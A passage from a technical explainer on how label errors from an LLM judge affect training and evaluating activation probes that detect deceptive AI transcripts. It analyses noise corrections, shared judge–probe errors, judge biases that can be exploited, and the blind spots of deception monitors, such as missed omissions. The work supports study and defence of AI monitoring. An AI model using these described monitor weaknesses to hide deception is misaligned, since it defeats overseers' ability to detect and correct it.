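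Votes from different models, or from the same model with different prompts, share fewer errors than five runs of one prompt, but the judges may still have blind spots in common, as may human annotators. For part of the policy-violation data, Wu and Wei labelled an example positive if a majority of human annotators voted positive and negative if none did, and left the rest unlabelled.

Collecting five votes on every transcript would take 400,000 extra judgements. Most of the benefit comes from removing false positives, so the team can judge only the 2,580 positives twice more and keep those with at least two positive votes out of three. This takes 5,160 extra judgements. If errors are independent, it leaves 1,536 deceptive transcripts and about 20 honest ones, and contamination falls from 38% to 1.3%.

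### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A team that knows its error rates can build them into the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula that works for class-conditional noise. Let ℓ₁ be the loss that a transcript's score would incur if the transcript were deceptive, and ℓ₀ the loss if it were honest. For a positive label, the corrected loss in the worked example is

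[(1 − ρ₀)ℓ₁ − ρ₁ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) = 1.253ℓ₁ − 0.253ℓ₀

and for a negative label it is

[(1 − ρ₁)ℓ₀ − ρ₀ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) = 1.013ℓ₀ − 0.013ℓ₁

On average, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss with the true labels. Among the honest transcripts, the 980 with false labels push the probe towards "deceptive" with a total weight of 980 × 1.253, or 1,228. The 97,020 with correct labels each push back a little, for the same total. The two cancel if the false labels are scattered at random among the honest transcripts.

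The same paper gives a simpler version, which multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 + ρ₁ − ρ₀)/2 for positive labels and (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2 for negative ones. Here the weights are 0.595 and 0.405, so a positive label counts about 1.5 times as much as a negative one. This moves the cut-off back to where it would be with correct labels. If both error rates are the same, the weights are equal and nothing changes. The simpler version therefore can't help with Long and Servedio's dataset, on which equal random flips ruin a linear probe. The full correction can, given exact rates and unlimited data, because it recovers the loss the true labels would have produced.

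Neither version of the corrected loss adds information. With plentiful data and a flexible probe, random errors leave the ranking intact, so the main gain is a better cut-off. With little data, the full correction can do harm. For logistic regression, the corrected loss on a positive label is the ordinary loss minus 0.253 times the score, so it falls without limit as the score rises. A probe with more weights than examples can keep lowering it by memorising the labels, so it needs a penalty on the weights. In a low-dimensional test on synthetic data, Natarajan et al. did reach over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

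### When the assumed rates are wrong

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019), a paper on how to avoid needing the error rates, calls this need the bottleneck in applying such corrections. The next table shows the results of applying the full correction with various assumed error rates when the true rates are 20% and 1%. Fitting a logistic probe sets its constant b so that its predicted probabilities add up to the number in the third column. The last column gives the true probability of deception at which a flexible probe's score would reach 50%.

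| Assumed miss rate | Assumed false-label rate | Implied deceptive transcripts | Cut-off in true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0% | 2,580 | 62% |
| 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 50% |
| 20% | 0% | 3,225 | 49% |
| 20% | 2% | 744 | 51% |
| 20% | 3% | −545 | 51% |
| 10% | 1% | 1,775 | 56% |
| 40% | 1% | 2,678 | 37% |

An error in the miss rate mainly moves the cut-off, and only a large error moves it far. Errors in the false-label rate matter much more because deception is rare. Overestimating that rate by one percentage point removes more than half of the deceptive transcripts from the calculation. If the team assumes a rate of 3%, it assumes more false labels than there are positive labels, so the estimated number of deceptive transcripts is negative. No value of the constant b can make the predicted probabilities add up to a negative number, so training keeps lowering b indefinitely.

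Auditors need a large sample to estimate the rate precisely enough. If they found 10 false labels among 1,000 honest transcripts, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the implied number of deceptive transcripts would fall from about 2,600 to 1,000.

*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) shows how to estimate the noise rates without an audit. If some transcripts are certainly honest and others certainly deceptive, the lowest probability of being labelled deceptive is ρ₀ and the highest is 1 − ρ₁. Here those probabilities are 0.01 and 0.80, so ρ₀ is 0.01 and ρ₁ is 0.20. The paper also proves that any of the usual losses can then work if each example is weighted according to how likely its label is to be right.

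This method fails when the errors are systematic. If the judge catches every outright lie and misses every omission, the probabilities range from 0 to 1, so the method estimates both error rates as zero. Supplying the correct average error rates of 20% and 1% doesn't help. The correction would raise the target for outright lies from 1 to 1.25 and lower the target for omissions from 0 to −0.01, which is still below the target for honest transcripts.

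Developers can also avoid estimating the rates by trying several weights and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues choose the weight this way and extend the method to measures suited to rare classes, such as the average of the two classes' accuracies. But the validation labels have to be correct. If the team picks the weight that gives the highest accuracy on the judge's own labels, it returns to the 62% cut-off, because that cut-off agrees with the judge most often.

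### Finding and deleting suspect labels

Cleaning methods look for individual labels that are probably wrong. Confident learning, one of the best known, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict the rest, rotating the parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
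3. Count the examples that carry one label but whose predicted probability for the other class reaches that class's threshold. This estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong.
4. Rank the examples by how little probability the classifier gives to their own label, and delete that many from the bottom.

The method finds every wrong label when the judge's errors are random and the classifier is good. The classifier gives every deceptive transcript a predicted probability of 0.80 for "deceptive" and every honest one 0.01. The threshold for "deceptive" is 0.50, so the method finds all 400 deceptive transcripts the judge missed. The threshold for "honest" is 0.987, so it also finds the 980 honest transcripts falsely marked deceptive, which have a predicted probability of 0.99 for "honest".

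The judge that misses 5% of outright lies and 80% of omissions labels 80 omissions correctly. If the classifier can't tell omissions from honest transcripts, it predicts "honest" for these 80 as confidently as for the 980 false positives, and the method deletes them all. Contamination among the positive labels falls from 38% to zero, but the training set no longer has any omissions labelled as deceptive. Even if the classifier partly recognises omissions and gives them a 0.20 probability of being deceptive, they rank right after the false labels, so a team that deletes 1,060 labels instead of 980 deletes all 80 omissions as well.

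Losing genuine positives matters most when positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on as few as one to ten positive examples of spam. Adding an equal number of positives written by a language model raised AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Deleting half of a small set of genuine positives could therefore lower performance by about as much. Adding ten or twenty times as many synthetic examples lowered performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

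They also found that a team with few positive examples should keep its extra negatives rather than discard them to balance the training set. Compared with a balanced set, using 1,750 negatives improved AUROC by 0.045 on spam, and using 340 improved it by 0.055 on dishonest answers from MASK. The advantage almost disappeared once there were 50 to 150 positives.

Having people check suspect examples is safer than deleting them. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows how to find which labels need checking when the error rate varies between examples but stays below a known maximum. For example, if no honest transcript has more than a 1% chance of being labelled deceptive, any transcript whose probability of being labelled deceptive is above 0.505 is more likely deceptive than not. If no deceptive transcript has more than an 80%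 chance of being labelled honest, any transcript for which that probability is below 0.10 is more likely honest. People relabel a random sample of the transcripts in between, and the relabelled transcripts get more weight in training to make up for their small number.

With that judge and a classifier that recognises omissions, the omissions have an observed probability of 0.20, so people check them. But this depends on assuming the right maximum miss rate. A team that assumed a maximum of 50% would set the lower limit at 0.25 and automatically label every omission honest.

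Other methods change labels instead of removing them. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes an estimate of the noise into account, wait until its training loss has settled, and then gradually blend its predictions into the labels. On six image and text datasets, this removed about a quarter of the label errors on average, more than the earlier methods they tested. According to the paper, some earlier methods copy the labels of similar examples, which fails near the boundary between classes, where similar examples can rightly have different labels. Others rely on a model's own predictions, which can reinforce its mistakes because each round trains the model on errors it introduced in the previous round. Both weaknesses are serious for a detector of subtle deception, because subtle deception may look very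 much like honesty.

### Examples in matched pairs

Another approach is to build examples whose labels are hard to get wrong. Wu and Wei use pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. The harmful question in one pair is which printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes at home", and the harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". For policy violations, they show the same content twice, once with a rule it breaks and once with a rule it doesn't.

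The benefit is easiest to see in a difference-of-means probe. Averaging over pairs gives

w = the average of (x₁ − x₀)

where x₁ and x₀ are the activations for the harmful and harmless versions. Topic, length and tone are the same in both, so their effects largely cancel. Politeness, for example, is equally common on both sides, so a probe gains nothing by measuring it. Checkervarty uses the same idea in test data. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair one prompt with a harmful and a harmless answer, so a probe that has learned only the topic scores at chance.

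Pairing harmful texts with harmless twins doesn't remove regularities in the words that differ between them. When Claude wrote the harmless twins for Wu and Wei, "never" appeared only in the harmful text in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless text, and "own" leaned the other way by 14,815 pairs. This happened even though Wu and Wei kept a running count of such words to guide the writing. Editing many pairs afterwards reduced the imbalances only to 7,377 and 5,988, so a probe could still gain some accuracy by detecting "never".

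The other limitation is realism. Changing a few words is a natural way to make a fact false or a request harmless, but it is much harder to turn a long agent transcript with a hidden side task into an honest one that is otherwise the same. Pairs also cover only the kinds of deception their writers think of, so if nobody writes pairs about omissions, the probe may not detect omissions, even with perfect labels.

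### A few correct labels or many cheap ones?

When the judge's errors are random, the earlier calculations suggest that a correct label is worth about two of the judge's. The judge's 100,000 labels are about as useful as 1,000 correct positives, while labelling the same transcripts correctly would yield 2,000. If a correct label costs ten times as much as one of the judge's, it is therefore better to buy the judge's labels. When the errors are systematic, no number of the judge's labels can make up for the omissions it always misses. Ignoring the noise is already close to the best that any method can do with noisy labels alone, so any large improvement requires outside information, such as trusted labels.

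*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested this trade-off by fine-tuning whole models. A small model labeled tasks such as science questions and reading comprehension, and each of its labels cost a tenth as much as a correct one. The main model, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tasks. One unit of budget buys one correct label.

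| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best with a small budget, a mixture of cheap and correct labels worked best with a medium one, and buying only correct labels worked best with a large one. At a budget of 257, the mixture split the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On a broad knowledge test, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version.

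Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the correct labels on the examples the model was least certain about after training on the cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain about the size of the error bars, and made no difference at most other budgets. It could be the wrong strategy for a blind spot like the omissions, because a probe that has learned to treat omissions as honest is confident about them, so the team would never choose them for checking. A random selection might include some, although 1,000 random transcripts would contain only about four.

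Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on probes. In the closest experiment, McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic conversations and trained it further on examples from the kind of traffic it would monitor. As few as 32 of these examples improved the probe, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 were available. GPT-4o labelled both sets, so the gain came from more relevant examples rather than cleaner labels.

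Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a probe on up to 500 human judgements of which of two responses was better, used it to label 50,000 more pairs, and trained language models on those labels. This consistently beat training directly on the human judgements, even though on one dataset the probe agreed with the human labels only 57% to 62% of the time. The probe's errors must have been at least partly random or hard for the models to copy. They did not train monitors this way, and a probe that can't recognise omissions would pass that failure on to all 50,000 labels.

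### Matching the repair to the error

A team needs to know which kind of label error it has before choosing a repair. It can get a first indication by asking the judge to relabel examples that the judge is known to have mislabeled.

| Main problem | Most useful repair | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, few labels | More labels or repeated votes, with a strong penalty on the weights | Some loss of precision |
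| Random errors, many labels | A corrected cut-off | Very little, if the error rates are right |
| False labels among rare positives | A second and third judgement of every positive | All the misses |
| A known type of example that the judge gets wrong | A better rule or prompt for the judge, and correctly labelled examples of that type | Types that nobody has noticed |
| Errors linked to tone, topic or length | Matched pairs | Patterns in the words that differ |
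| An unknown systematic error | Trusted labels on a random sample | Types too rare to appear in the sample |
| Labels copied from a transcript to its parts | Separate labels for the parts | The judge's errors on each part |

Many teams will have several of these problems at once, and then the order of repairs matters. In the worked example, judging the positives again takes little effort and removes most of the random false labels, but it also removes most of the few omissions that the judge had caught. The team should look for omissions among the outvoted transcripts before discarding them, and add its own examples of omission before training the probe.

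## How do label errors in the test set distort the measured detection rate?

After repairing its training labels, the team still has to test the probe, and the test labels often come from the same judge that labeled the training data. Suppose the team tests three probes on the 100,000 transcripts in the worked example. The perfect probe makes no mistakes. The good probe catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the judge's. The copying probe reproduces the judge's decisions exactly.

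### Three probes on one noisy test set

| Probe | True detection rate | True false-alarm rate | Measured detection rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 62% | 0.41% |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 56% | 1.4% |
| Copying | 80% | 1% | 100% | 0% |

The perfect probe flags all 2,000 deceptive transcripts. The judge labelled 1,600 of them deceptive, but also gave that label to 980 honest transcripts, so the measured detection rate is 1,600 out of 2,580. The 400 deceptive transcripts that the judge missed count as false alarms.

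The good probe flags 1,440 of the 1,600 and about 10 of the 980, for a total of 1,450 out of 2,580. Its apparent false alarms are 970 honest transcripts and 360 deceptive ones that the judge missed.

The copying probe flags exactly what the judge marked, so its measured detection rate is perfect. A team that trusted these measurements would choose it, even though it is the worst of the three at detection. The test also penalises a probe for finding deception that the judge can't see, although finding it is one of the main reasons to read activations.

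If D is the true detection rate, F is the true false-alarm rate and the probe's errors are independent of the judge's, the measured rates are

measured detection rate = (1 − α)D + αF

measured false-alarm rate = βD + (1 − β)F

Most of the distortion is in the detection rate, because α, the share of examples labeled deceptive that are actually honest, is 38%, while β, the share of examples labeled honest that are actually deceptive, is only 0.41%. If half the collection were deceptive, α would be 1.2% and β 17%, and most of the distortion would be in the false-alarm rate. The good probe would then have a measured detection rate of 89% and a measured false-alarm rate of 16%.

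### What happens to AUROC

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random positive above a random negative. On a noisy test set, either label may be wrong, which gives four kinds of pair. Let A be the true AUROC.

| Positive label | Negative label | Share of pairs | Chance that the positive label has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | (1 − α)(1 − β) = 61.8% | A |
| Wrong | Right | α(1 − β) = 37.8% | 0.5 |
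| Right | Wrong | (1 − α)β = 0.25% | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | αβ = 0.16% | 1 − A |

When only one label is wrong, both transcripts belong to the same true class, so the probe can do no better than chance. When both are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up the results gives

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2

Menon and colleagues gave a different proof of this formula in 2015. They showed that label noise changes balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, in the same way at any threshold, and then wrote AUROC as an average over thresholds.

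In the worked example, the measured AUROC is 0.616A + 0.192, where A is the true AUROC. A true AUROC of 0.98 is measured as about 0.80, one of 0.90 as 0.75, and even a perfect probe gets 0.81. The probes stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink by more than a third, so telling them apart takes a larger test set.

### The independence assumption

The formulas assume that, among transcripts of the same true class, the probe is as likely to flag those the judge mislabeled as those it labeled correctly. For AUROC, the two groups must also have the same distribution of probe scores. Random label errors meet both conditions if the probe wasn't trained on the test transcripts. Systematic errors meet them only if the features that mislead the judge don't also affect the probe.

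The measured detection rate depends heavily on whether the probe's errors are independent of the judge's. The good probe makes 980 false alarms and misses 200 deceptive transcripts. If the errors are independent, the judge makes the same error on about 10 of the false alarms and 40 of the misses, and the measured detection rate is 56%. If the probe and judge never made the same error, the rate would be 54%. If they shared as many errors as possible, it would be 100%, with a measured false-alarm rate of 0.21%. Independence therefore gives a detection rate close to the minimum, and shared errors can raise it substantially.

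A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how quickly this happens. If two classifiers have error rates p₁ and p₂ on the same class, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of examples that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With both false-alarm rates at 1%, the first term is 10 of the 98,000 honest transcripts. A correlation of 0.28 between the false alarms adds about 270 more. If the misses have the same correlation, the good probe's measured detection rate rises from 56% to 69%, although the probe hasn't changed.

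A team can use the measured AUROC to check the independence assumption. If the probe's errors are independent of the judge's, the measured AUROC can't exceed 1 − (α + β)/2, which is 0.81 here. A probe that clearly exceeds this ceiling must share the judge's errors, unless the team has overestimated the contamination. A result below the ceiling doesn't establish independence.

A more direct check is for auditors to relabel a sample of the judge's positives. In a sample of 200, they should find about 76 honest transcripts. A probe whose errors are independent of the judge's would flag about one of those 76, so 20 flags would be strong evidence that the probe and the judge share errors. Testing for shared misses takes far more work, because only one in 244 of the judge's negative labels is wrong.

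### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on a leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another with 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models even when they shared neither.

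The researchers then used one model as a judge and scored the others against its answers, which closely resembles the three-probe test. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models related to it. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong whenever the judge's answer was wrong.

The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to deception labels. With only two labels, classifiers that are both wrong about a transcript always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same transcript. Benchmark errors can also make models look more alike than they are, because when the official answer is wrong, two accurate models are both marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. As models improve, these cases make up a larger share of their apparent errors, which may explain part of the link between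 accuracy and agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges are wrong about the same items. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

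9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Majority voting did not beat the best single judge by more than noise. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall. However, a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

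*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that all nine judges tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

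Reading activations instead of text doesn't appear to make different models' errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models assess the same true and false claims. For false claims, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for difference-of-means probes and 0.25 for the models' own yes-or-no answers. They thought wrong benchmark labels were unlikely to explain the probes' higher figure, because the gap was largest on the dataset with the fewest wrong labels.

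Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26. In the worked example, that would reduce the good probe's measured detection rate from 73% to 68%, still well above the 56% expected if errors were independent. Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps, but it doesn't justify using the formulas for independent errors. These correlations come from comparing probes with probes and answers with answers, so the correlation between a probe and a text judge could be higher or lower.

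### Biases that a probe could copy

Judges can share errors because they respond to the same irrelevant features. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed how answers were presented but not their content, for example by adding the prefix "GPT-2:" or a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. These changes shifted seven judges' scores.

In three open models, the researchers traced the shifts to a few directions in the judge's activations. Adding one of these directions reproduced the bias on unaltered answers, and subtracting it restored the original scores on altered answers. A linear readout of these directions predicted which answers the judge would mark down on three unfamiliar benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text.

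The readout shows that at least some of a judge's bias is a linear function of its activations, so a linear probe on those activations could learn it. The risk that the probe copies the bias is therefore greatest when the judge is the monitored model itself or a closely related model. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the bias can be read as easily from an unrelated model's activations.

Nobody has a complete list of these biases. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for new ones and found between 14 and 48 in each of seven open models. One was a preference for novel information. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit the biases raised these judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because the paper counted a bias as real if it raised the error rate on the same test set. On a harder benchmark built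 with this method, four of five leading models did no better than chance. A team that checks its probe only for known biases could easily miss one that the probe has learned from its judge.

### Training and testing with the same judge

Using one judge to label both the training and test sets is the most obvious way to create shared errors. McKenzie and colleagues labelled both sets with GPT-4o, which also wrote the probes' training conversations. The probes had about 8,000 examples of how GPT-4o used the term "high-stakes", while the prompted language-model monitors had only the instructions. The best prompted monitor still did better until the probes were trained on further examples from the same sources as the test data. Some of the probes' gain may have come from learning how GPT-4o labels each source. In the researchers' manual checks, people sometimes agreed with GPT-4o more than with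 one another, but this doesn't rule out shared errors in the conversations they didn't check.

The choice of test labels can affect how a probe compares with other monitors, as it did for the Iris Cyber Probe. When the test labels came from the same process as its training labels, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Alfano and colleagues also tested both on CyberSecEval, where harmful and benign requests come from separate collections, so no judge is needed to label them. At false-alarm rates up to 10%, the probe's rescaled AUROC was 0.867, slightly below Kimi K3's 0.877.

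The labels may not be the only reason the advantage disappeared, because CyberSecEval consists of isolated requests and the probe was trained on long sessions. The probe also did well when another company's judge decided which attacks had succeeded. In a replay of recorded attacks, it reduced the share that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe has clearly learned more than how one judge assigns labels, but its 20-point lead over Kimi K3 may overstate its advantage.

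### Very low false-alarm targets

Suppose the team wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The perfect probe appears to miss this target because its measured rate is 0.41%. A probe that catches 90% of deception and has a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% has a measured rate of 0.47%. Reducing its true rate to 0.01% lowers the measured rate only to 0.38%, because nearly all the remaining apparent false alarms are deceptive transcripts that the judge mislabeled as honest.

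If the team raises the threshold until the measured false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the probe can flag only 97 of the 97,420 transcripts labelled honest. If the label errors are independent, even a probe that ranks every transcript correctly could then catch at most about 24% of deception. The copying probe passes the test with a measured rate of zero, although its true rate is ten times the target.

Very low targets are hard to verify even with correct labels. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of independent negatives needed to certify a threshold. If the team sets the threshold at the highest score among m honest transcripts, it can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most f when

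m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

The last column of the next table shows how many deceptive transcripts the team should expect to find in a sample of that size from the judge's negatives.

| Target false-alarm rate | Honest transcripts needed | Expected deceptive ones among the judge's negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 299 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 |

A good probe gives those 12 deceptive transcripts very high scores, and the highest of those scores sets the threshold. The resulting monitor has few false alarms but misses most deception.

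Gao also reports errors that mislabelling is unlikely to have caused. In one experiment, the label recorded whether a software agent had carried out an attacker's instruction, which the test environment could check. A probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set at thresholds meant to allow 10%. The number of examples also limits how precisely these rates can be measured. One of Alfano and colleagues' text monitors flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still extended to 0.12%.

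### Tests that leave out disputed examples

Developers often remove examples with doubtful labels from the test set. McKenzie and colleagues dropped every test conversation that GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7 out of 10 for stakes, or labelled with a confidence below 8. This probably removed many wrong labels, but a deployed monitor has to score such conversations too.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of outright lies and 30% of omissions, so that its true detection rate is 82%, and its true false-alarm rate is 1%. Careful auditors label the test set and discard whatever they can't agree on:

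| Transcripts | Total | Discarded | Share of discarded ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright lies | 1,600 | 50 | 95% |
| Omissions | 400 | 300 | 30% |
| Honest | 98,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

Every remaining label is correct, and the auditors have discarded only 2.35% of the transcripts. But the probe's measured detection rate is now 91% and its false alarm rate is 0.6%, because the discarded transcripts include most of the omissions, which the probe usually misses, and the honest transcripts it is most likely to flag.

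McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did worse on datasets where human annotators agreed less, which suggests that unclear examples are harder for both probes and labellers. In a separate set of difficult prompts, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

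Keeping only the examples on which judges agree doesn't make the remaining labels correct. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. Agreement between runs of one judge is even less reliable. Suppose we keep only the transcripts that the judge that misses 5% of outright lies and 80% of omissions labels the same way twice. If its errors are otherwise random, this removes all but about 10 of the 980 false "deceptive" labels. But only 16 of the 400 omissions remain labeled "deceptive", while 256 remain labeled "honest". The probe's measured detection rate would be 94%, although its true rate is 82%.

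Developers can show the effect of such exclusions by reporting how many examples they left out and how many of those the probe flagged, neither of which requires a correct label.

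## How can the monitor's true error be bounded?

The good probe flags 1,450 of the 2,580 transcripts that the judge labelled deceptive and 1,330 of the 97,420 that it labelled honest. Many detection rates fit these counts. How far a team can narrow the range depends on what it assumes about the judge's errors and how many transcripts it can have relabelled.

### Bounds that allow for shared errors

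Suppose the team knows the judge's error rates exactly, but not whether the probe tends to make the same mistakes. The error rates determine how many transcripts are deceptive:

π = (share of positive labels − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀) = (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.02

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it gives 2,000 deceptive transcripts, which means the judge missed 400 of them and wrongly labeled 980 others as deceptive. The team can then calculate the minimum and maximum number of deceptive transcripts that the probe could have flagged.

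| Flagged transcripts | Fewest deceptive | Most deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 that the judge labelled deceptive | 470, if the probe flagged all 980 honest ones | 1,450 |
| 1,330 that the judge labelled honest | 0 | 400 |
| Total, out of 2,000 | 470 (24%) | 1,850 (93%) |

The false-alarm rate falls from 2.4% to 0.95% as the detection rate rises across this range, because each extra flagged transcript that is deceptive is one fewer false alarm. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives these bounds for medical tests and proves that they are the narrowest possible without a further assumption.

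The bounds can be much tighter when the reference labels contain no false positives. A manufacturer compared its rapid COVID-19 test with laboratory PCR tests and found an apparent miss rate of 15.4%. Obradović assumed that PCR missed 10% of infections and never gave a false positive, and put the rapid test's true miss rate between 20% and 23.9%. Under that assumption, everyone PCR marked as infected really was infected. In the worked example, by contrast, the 980 false labels cause most of the uncertainty.

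Obradović considers two tests with a tendency to wrongly agree, which means that when the reference test is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This assumption lowers the upper bound on the probe's detection rate but leaves the lower bound unchanged. If it holds for missed deception, the probe flags at most 200 of the judge's 400 misses, and its detection rate is at most 82.5%. If it also holds for false labels, the maximum is 58%. The good probe's errors are independent of the judge's, so both limits would exclude its true detection rate of 90%.

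Overall accuracy is much easier to bound. The probe disagrees with the judge on 2,460 transcripts, and the judge is wrong about 1,380. The probe must therefore be wrong about at least 1,080 and at most 3,840, so its accuracy is between 96.2% and 98.9%, which is the measured accuracy plus or minus the 1.4% label-error rate. Like the learning bounds based on relative signal strength, this bound is little help in judging how well the probe handles a rare class, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

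### Correcting for known error rates

If the probe's errors are independent of the judge's, the counts give two equations for its detection rate D and false-alarm rate F:

1,600D + 980F = 1,450

400D + 97,020F = 1,330

The solution is D = 90% and F = 1%, which are the probe's true rates.

This answer depends heavily on the assumed false-label rate. The next table varies only that rate and keeps the observed counts and the 20% miss rate fixed.

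| Assumed false-label rate | Implied deceptive transcripts | Detection rate if errors are independent | Range without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,616 | 69% | 37–75% |
| 0.8% | 2,247 | 80% | 30–85% |
| 1.0% | 2,000 | 90% | 24–93% |
| 1.2% | 1,751 | 103% | 15–100% |

A detection rate of 103% is impossible, so a team that got this result would know that at least one of its assumptions was wrong. With an assumed rate of 0.5%, the team would have no such sign of an error. The assumed miss rate has little effect on the corrected detection rate here. Halving it to 10% leaves the corrected rate at 90%, because this changes the estimated number of deceptive transcripts only among the negatives.

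To measure a false-label rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, auditors would have to check

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

honest transcripts. As the table shows, even that precision leaves the detection rate anywhere from 80% to the maximum. Sampling from the judge's positive labels is far cheaper. If auditors check 200 of the 2,580 and find that 76 are honest, they can put the total number of false labels at 980, give or take about 170. The 9,500 honest transcripts would give 980 plus or minus 196.

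Reusing error rates measured on another model's transcripts would save this work, but it can make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points lower, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower.

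The quantity 1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀ is 0.79 for the judge in the worked example, but for Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a weak judge magnifies any mistake in the assumed rates. A deception judge could fail in the same way if it read one model's style better than another's.

### Estimating the judge's error rates within limits

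An alternative is to estimate the error rates and the share of deceptive transcripts together, while ruling out implausible values. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how often a model fails, which corresponds to π here. It uses a small set of examples labelled by both people and a judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge.

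In the set with both labels, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Judge's label: deceptive | Judge's label: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | π(1 − ρ₁) | πρ₁ |
| Truly honest | (1 − π)ρ₀ | (1 − π)(1 − ρ₀) |

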